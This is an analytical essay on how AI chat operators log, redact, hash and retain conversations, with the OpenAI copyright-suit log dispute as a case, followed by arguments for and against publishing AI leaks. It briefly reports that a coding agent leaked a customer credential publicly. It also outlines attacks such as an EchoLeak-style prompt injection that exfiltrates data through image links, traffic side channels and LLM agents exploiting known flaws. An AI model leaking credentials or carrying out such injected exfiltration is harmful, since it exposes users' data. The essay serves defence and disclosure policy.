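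Stein thought users' privacy interests were weaker here than in an earlier case about wiretaps, partly because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them "in the normal course of its business". By this reasoning, a company that routinely keeps conversations has a weaker privacy argument when somebody demands them. Privacy advocates can fairly reply that only unstored data is safe from such a demand. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, who teaches at the University of Vermont, says that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. This is a fair criticism of copies that serve only the operator, but it goes a little too far, since many users want to return to their old chats.

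### Redaction that removed too much

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, according to a brief by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Wang noted that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before evidence gathering ended. The publishers say that even this version hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

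In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, with protections for users' privacy. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes the order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations predated a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had assembled the larger collection by June 2023 and used such collections in its own evaluations. Copies made for testing can therefore become evidence, and an operator that deletes a conversation from its main log may forget that a test set still contains it.

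In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began. They also say it kept deleting logs despite the May 2025 order, and so had to replace over a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample. OpenAI disputes their account, replying that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). If the publishers are right, some users and the court were wrong to think the order had stopped OpenAI from deleting chats.

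The copyright claims themselves were still undecided at the beginning of November 2026. Publishers with claims over 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What each kind of record is good for

An operator can store something less than the full conversation. The main options differ in how much they help an investigator and how much they reveal to anyone else who obtains them:

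| Record | What an investigator can do | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read the attack and see exactly what data it took | Everything users wrote, including passwords that still work |
| Redacted text | Follow the attack, but perhaps not identify the data | Private stories without names, and any secrets the filter missed |
| Metadata only | Reconstruct who used which tools and when | People's habits, and sometimes their problems |
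| Keyed hashes | Find every record that contains a known item | Which records share an item, but not what it is |
| Aggregate statistics | Notice an unusual rise in activity | Little about anyone, if the groups are large |

In an attack like EchoLeak, statistics might show a sudden rise in images loaded from outside the company. Metadata could show that the assistant retrieved a stranger's email just before one of these images loaded, and an unusually long image address would suggest that the request carried data out. An engineer could then search for the same pattern among other employees. But without the text, the engineer couldn't confirm that the email contained instructions or tell a client what the attacker had obtained.

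Logging redacted text is often a good compromise, but its value depends on the filter. None of the filters that Ahrend and colleagues tested caught every leak, while OpenAI's redactions hid so much that the judge found the data useless. Redaction also protects users more if the operator does it before writing the log. For the lawsuit, OpenAI redacted copies of stored conversations, which protects users from the publishers but not from someone who breaks into the original store.

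Metadata isn't harmless either, since a record of which assistants somebody uses, and how often, can be revealing without a word of the conversation.

### Why the hash needs a key

Hashes let an investigator search a log for a known item without the log storing that item in readable form. Suppose a bank learns that criminals are selling 40 customers' Social Security numbers and suspects that its AI assistant leaked them. If the log stored a hash of each number instead of the number itself, the bank could hash the 40 numbers and see which conversations contained them.

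A plain hash gives almost no protection here. Social Security numbers have nine digits, so there are at most

10⁹ = 1,000,000,000

of them. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try every one in about a second, and match each hash in a stolen log to its number. Adding a different random value to each entry would stop a thief from cracking the whole log at once. But if the log stores that value beside the hash, each entry takes only another second. The bank would also lose the ability to find matching entries with a single search.

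A keyed hash mixes a secret key K into the calculation:

stored value = HMAC(K, number),

where HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash. The thief now has to know K before testing any guess. A random key of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. If the key leaks, however, the thief is back to about a second. The bank should therefore store it well away from the log, for example in a separate device that calculates hashes without ever releasing the key.

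Someone without the key could still mount a slower attack if they can read the log and use the assistant. They could type in a guess, see which hash appears in the log, and look for the same hash in other entries. Each guess takes a request, so this would be impractical for a billion numbers but easy for a short list of names. An operator therefore still needs to limit who can read the log, even if it contains only keyed hashes.

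Hashes also match only exact copies. One extra comma in a message changes its hash completely, so hashing whole messages would rarely connect two versions of the same malicious email. Hashing the web links or account numbers in each message would work better.

### Tools that record whole agent sessions

Developers have a strong reason to log full text, because an agent's mistake at its thirtieth step may come from something it read at its fourth. Monitoring tools such as LangSmith can record each prompt, reply, tool call and tool result in a session. The log of one session may therefore include pages of a customer's files and the results of several database searches, far more than the customer typed.

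These records often go to the company that makes the tool, so one more organisation can read the conversations. In June 2025 Noma Security described AgentSmith, a flaw in LangSmith that let an attacker publish an agent in its public library with settings that sent the agent's traffic through the attacker's server. The attacker could then capture the prompts, uploaded files and model provider key of anyone who tried the agent there. LangSmith's maker had fixed the flaw in November 2024. The flaw exposed live traffic, not the archive of recorded sessions, but a stolen provider key can be valuable on its own.

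Developers can record everything at little risk while testing with invented customers. For real customers, a better default is to leave prompts and replies unrecorded unless the developer turns recording on. This is the default in the generative AI conventions of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software. The conventions also allow developers to store the text separately and put only a reference to it in the monitoring record. A company can then give its engineers the timings and errors for every session, and show the text only to the people investigating a particular failure.

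### How long to keep each record

The amount of data at risk grows with the time an operator keeps it. If a service stores r conversations a day and deletes each after T days, a thief who copies everything at once gets

r × T.

An operator that logs a million conversations a day holds 30 million with a 30-day limit and 365 million with a one-year limit. An intruder who stays and copies new entries as they arrive gets those stored conversations plus everything logged during the stay. If the intruder stays for 60 days, cutting the limit from 30 days to seven reduces the loss from 90 million conversations to 67 million, only about a quarter. Short retention protects well against a single theft but much less against an open database that nobody notices for months, like Vyro AI's.

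Short retention also limits how far back an investigator can look. By the time Dragos published its findings in November, a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted everything from July, when the thefts began.

These differences are a reason to set separate limits. For most chat services, it seems reasonable to keep metadata and records of who opened the logs for about a year, since intruders may go unnoticed for months. The operator could keep redacted text for about 30 days, and keep a session's text longer only when there is a specific reason to investigate that session. Chat history that users choose to keep needs separate storage that security staff can't search at will. A service that handles medical questions might reasonably keep less text, and one whose agents can move money might keep more, because its customers may need proof of what an agent did.

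Operators should also set these limits before a dispute begins. US courts expect a company to suspend routine deletion once it has reason to anticipate a lawsuit, so a company that deletes logs after that point can be accused of destroying evidence, as OpenAI was.

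## Whether publishing a leak does more harm than good

An operator that finds signs of a break-in in its logs, or a researcher who finds a leak in someone else's product, has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. An accurate description of a leak is itself an information hazard because it may help someone exploit the leak.

### How a warning can do damage

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of these forms fit AI leaks well.

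A data hazard comes from specific details. If a researcher had published the address of Vyro AI's open database before the company closed it, anyone could have copied login tokens from it. An idea hazard is a general idea that can enable harm even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all that a capable developer needs. Similarly, once it was known that the lengths of encrypted packets could reveal a chatbot's words, a good engineer could probably have worked out the attack.

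A report can create an attention hazard by pointing to something already public. Shared chatbot conversations were on the Internet Archive before 404 Media wrote about them, but few people would have thought to look there. A report can also create a template hazard by giving people an example to imitate. Dragos described marketplace sellers who offered the lowest price and kept their customers' prompts, and other sellers could copy that business without much technical skill.

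A researcher can remove most data hazards by leaving out addresses and keys, but can hardly warn the public about a leak without conveying the idea behind it. Trying to suppress the idea may also make things worse. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression shows an adversary that the information is valuable, and that the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that sends lawyers after a researcher may draw attention to its own flaw in the same way.

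### The case for publishing

Supporters of disclosure often argue that attackers can find the flaw anyway. This is true of many AI leaks. Device search engines had listed Vyro's database for months, and anyone can record their own traffic and see how a chatbot's packets vary. It is much less true of Sun and Xiao's attack on shared caches, which required a close study of how serving programs schedule their work.

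Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for whether an attacker would have had the knowledge without the publication. They warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because an intelligence service may gain nothing from a paper that would help thousands of less skilled people. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, since every team could make it. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

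Another premise is that defenders can't act on what they don't know. Dragos found that three hosting providers had been breached, and none of them had noticed the thefts. But Dragos could tell three companies privately, so this premise supports publication only when the researcher can't reach all the defenders that way. That is often the case with AI leaks. For example, nobody has a list of all the small developers whose apps stream a model's answers without padding, or of everyone who uses those apps.

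The remaining premise is that vendors fix flaws faster when the flaws are made public. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

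A faster patch doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks. Suppose a vendor would take 100 days on average to fix a secret flaw, with the same chance of finishing on any day. Multiplying that chance by 2.5 cuts the average to 40 days. Let a₀ be the number of attacks a day while the flaw is secret and a₁ the number after publication. Publishing immediately reduces the expected number of attacks before the patch only if

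40 × a₁ < 100 × a₀, or a₁ / a₀ < 2.5.

If criminals already use the flaw widely, publicity may add few attacks, and publishing immediately could be right. If nobody else knows about the flaw, a₀ is close to zero and publishing immediately mostly creates attacks. The calculation leaves out attacks on customers who are slow to install the patch. This omission matters less for a chatbot than for software on people's own computers, because the provider can update its servers for everyone.

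A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. In a separate study of attack data, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a previously unknown flaw was followed by a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers studied the patch. When an AI provider makes a change on its own servers, outsiders can see less of it, which is another reason to let providers fix a flaw before anyone describes it.

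Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. Whoever finds the leak tells the vendor privately and publishes when the fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common deadline. The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry without helping attackers in the meantime. But vendors have to believe the threat, so a researcher who keeps quiet after a missed deadline makes other vendors more likely to delay.

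### What Kerckhoffs's principle does and doesn't support

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A design is hard to keep secret and expensive to replace, but an army can change a key quickly. Advocates of openness often cite this principle against "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

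A good test for a defence in an AI system is whether it still works when attackers know about it. Padding every packet to the same size passes, because an eavesdropper who knows about the padding still learns nothing from the sizes. A bank chatbot fails if the only thing enforcing its transaction limit is a system prompt that customers aren't supposed to see.

However, the principle is advice to designers, so it doesn't imply that anyone who finds a flaw should publish it. A badly designed system doesn't become safer because more attackers understand it. The principle also depends on the owner being able to replace the secret. Developers can replace a leaked key in minutes, but this isn't possible for information such as a patient's diagnosis.

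### The case for withholding

The legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model in 2004 that weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise it, publishing open-source code helps defenders more, because flaws in software are hard to hide and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army that published the positions of its land mines would learn little from outsiders in return. Combining the two effects gives four cases, which can be illustrated with AI leaks:

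| | Defenders learn little | Defenders learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers learn little** | Publishing hardly matters: the width of an outdated model | Publish: a packet-size leak that is easy to find |
| **Attackers learn a lot** | Keep secret: a prompt that makes a model recite one person's phone number | Tell the vendor first: an unfixed flaw in an office assistant |

Swire also pointed out that a hidden defence loses its value as attackers test it. A minefield may surprise the first soldiers who cross it, but an attacker can probe software thousands of times with little effort. Most AI services are open to anyone with an account, so attackers can test their hidden defences in the same way.

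Shevlane and Dafoe are more sceptical about publishing AI research. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when both sides of the debate over that decision borrowed arguments from computer security. Vendors can often patch software within weeks, but nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which criminals exploit when they imitate a chief executive's voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

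That conclusion probably doesn't apply to most of the leaks described so far. A leaking cache or share button is a flaw in one system, and its operator can usually fix it for everybody at once. But some leaks are much harder to fix, including signals from chips already in use, text a model has memorised, and streaming code spread across thousands of small apps. Shevlane and Dafoe compare such problems to a flaw in master-key locks, published in 2003, which let someone with an ordinary key work out the building's master key. The researcher who found it knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the system.

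Whether the vendor can patch a flaw matters less than whether anyone who learns of it can do something useful. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix for TEE.fail, an attack on hardware-protected memory, but disclosure may still help customers, who can stop relying on that protection where strangers have physical access to the servers. A person whose phone number a model reveals can't avoid the leak in this way. The model's developer needs the exact prompt to block it, but the public needs at most to know that such leaks happen.

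Publication can also lower the skill an attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain the most because they can use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. Who benefits depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight mainly helps skilled attackers, working code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train it. A researcher can therefore publish a measurement and hold back the tool, though this makes it harder for others to check the result or test a defence.

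### Whisper Leak and the vendors that did nothing

By the time McDonald and Bar Or published Whisper Leak, their attack on encrypted traffic, four of the companies they had notified had added protections, while some others had declined to act or never replied. In its announcement, Microsoft named the four and advised worried users to prefer providers with protections, but it didn't name the providers without them.

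Some users could have used those names to protect themselves. A journalist free to choose any chatbot already had four reasonable options, but a nurse whose hospital had chosen the model couldn't tell from the announcement whether to avoid using it on public Wi-Fi. An eavesdropper could find out by opening an account with any provider and inspecting the traffic. Publishing the names would therefore have helped users more than attackers, and leaving them out mainly protected the reputations of companies that had done nothing. A vendor still working on a fix would have had a better case for a few more weeks of silence. The researchers' technical paper lists the 28 models they tested, so a determined reader could identify some likely candidates.

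Microsoft also announced the public release of the data-collection code, the classifiers and a demonstration program that estimates how likely a conversation is to be about money laundering. A national intelligence service probably didn't need any of this, but a small internet provider or the administrator of a school network might be able to use these tools without being able to build them. The demonstration recognises only one fairly harmless topic, and a company can use the same code to test its own padding. Withholding the trained classifiers would have made little difference, since someone able to collect the data could probably train their own.

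On balance, publishing Whisper Leak seems clearly justified. Coordinated disclosure couldn't protect traffic that eavesdroppers had already recorded, but neither could a longer delay, and Weiss and colleagues had already published the basic idea in 2024. A list of unprotected services would have made the paper more useful.

### The number Carlini and colleagues kept back

Carlini and colleagues published their method for measuring a commercial model's width but agreed to keep the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo private. Withholding the widths was reasonable because customers could not have used them to protect anything, and a competitor might have learned a little about OpenAI's design choices.

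Withholding the exact figures also made little difference. Finlayson and colleagues independently published an estimate, so competitors soon had a good guess. The secrecy mainly hurt other researchers, who couldn't check their own measurements against the exact figures, though OpenAI's confirmation that the figures were right made up for much of this. The customers and providers who needed to know that logprobs and biases could expose a model's final layer learned it from the published method.

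### The providers that Dragos didn't name

The failure to name the breached hosting providers is harder to defend, because their customers could have used the names. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), published on 5 December, Dragos had not named the three providers it found to be breached, and OpenRouter had not named the three it removed as of 1 December.

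OpenRouter says it notified all potentially affected customers, whether or not their provider had made a public statement. This was the most important thing it could have done for its own customers. But a company that bought access directly from a breached provider, or through another router, has to rely on that provider to disclose the breach, even though the thieves already know which providers they stole from.

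A short delay in publishing a leak can be justified. Naming a provider before it has fixed the flaw may attract more intruders, and naming the wrong one could ruin a small company. Misidentification is a real risk because several businesses may handle the same prompt, although the risk was low in the largest breach, where Dragos had sent each stolen key to only one provider. Neither risk justifies withholding the news from customers once the provider has confirmed the theft and stopped it.

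Customers can protect themselves when a leak report names what was affected. *Security event* (2026), a notice from the hosting company Together AI, tells customers that an incident affected some of the prompts sent to its serverless service in June and July. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), one of the company's AI coding agents put a credential in a public code repository, and an intruder used it to download prompt samples that the company had collected for testing. The samples came from requests to three models, mostly on four days. A developer who sent a password to one of those models on 4 July would know to change it.

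Faisal also reports that the stolen data included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. OpenRouter links to notices from Together AI, Novita and Phala, but doesn't say whether these are the three providers it removed. It adds that not every affected provider has made a public statement, so customers of a provider missing from the list can't assume their prompts are safe.

Dragos also did not name the router that had been forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) notes that no customer was told about the forwarding. Dragos advises people to avoid reseller marketplaces, but customers couldn't follow that advice if their router was using one secretly. Strangers may still have the prompts it forwarded. If Dragos named the router, its customers could at least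 replace any keys they had sent.

Dragos published two names that ARTEX, an attacker's AI-driven testing tool, used to identify itself to other systems. Defenders can search their logs for these names. The attacker can easily change them, and KBY Technologies reports that such names appeared in only a small fraction of the traffic, so finding no match is weak evidence that the tool was absent. But publishing the names did not harm defenders, and the attacker learned only that someone had noticed.

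Withholding a detail can help investigators. Dragos had given the provider only part of the secret link, so when the full link later appeared on Feishu, Dragos could rule out its own warning as the source.

### Whether AI has shortened the useful interval

Coordinated disclosure works best if the vendor can fix a flaw before many attackers learn of it. AI could shorten the time available by helping attackers find the flaw on their own or exploit it sooner after publication.

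Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw after its patch was released fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. AI can't explain most of that drop, because attackers were getting faster before capable AI agents existed.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a published description in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 (87%) with the public description and one (7%) without it. This is good evidence that a description can greatly help an AI attacker. But 15 flaws is a small sample, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, which would presumably do better with or without the description.

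If newer models mainly improve at finding flaws without help, secrecy will protect users for less time and vendors should get shorter deadlines. If they mainly improve at turning descriptions into attacks, researchers should be more careful about which details they publish. Both are probably happening. Cato's researchers used AI agents to help find the ReLeak flaws in Microsoft's Copilot, and criminals can use agents the same way. For a service that runs on the provider's own servers, it therefore seems sensible to set a deadline well below 90 days where the fix is simple, and to hold back working attack code for some time after the fix. Codeway fixed its exposed apps within hours of hearing from a researcher. Fixing a flaw in a chip may require a new chip, however short the deadline.

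The Dragos study found that in some cases thieves tried stolen keys within hours, which shows how urgently the owners of those keys needed to know. A customer whose key was stolen in late October and who first heard about it from OpenRouter on 22 November had gone about three weeks without a warning. A provider that discovers such a theft can tell its customers to replace their keys the same day, without explaining how the thieves got in. The finding doesn't measure how fast attackers exploit a newly published flaw. It also isn't evidence that AI made attackers faster, since Constantin dates the attacker's use of ARTEX to 1 November, after the October thefts, and the attacker used it only to check keys already stolen.
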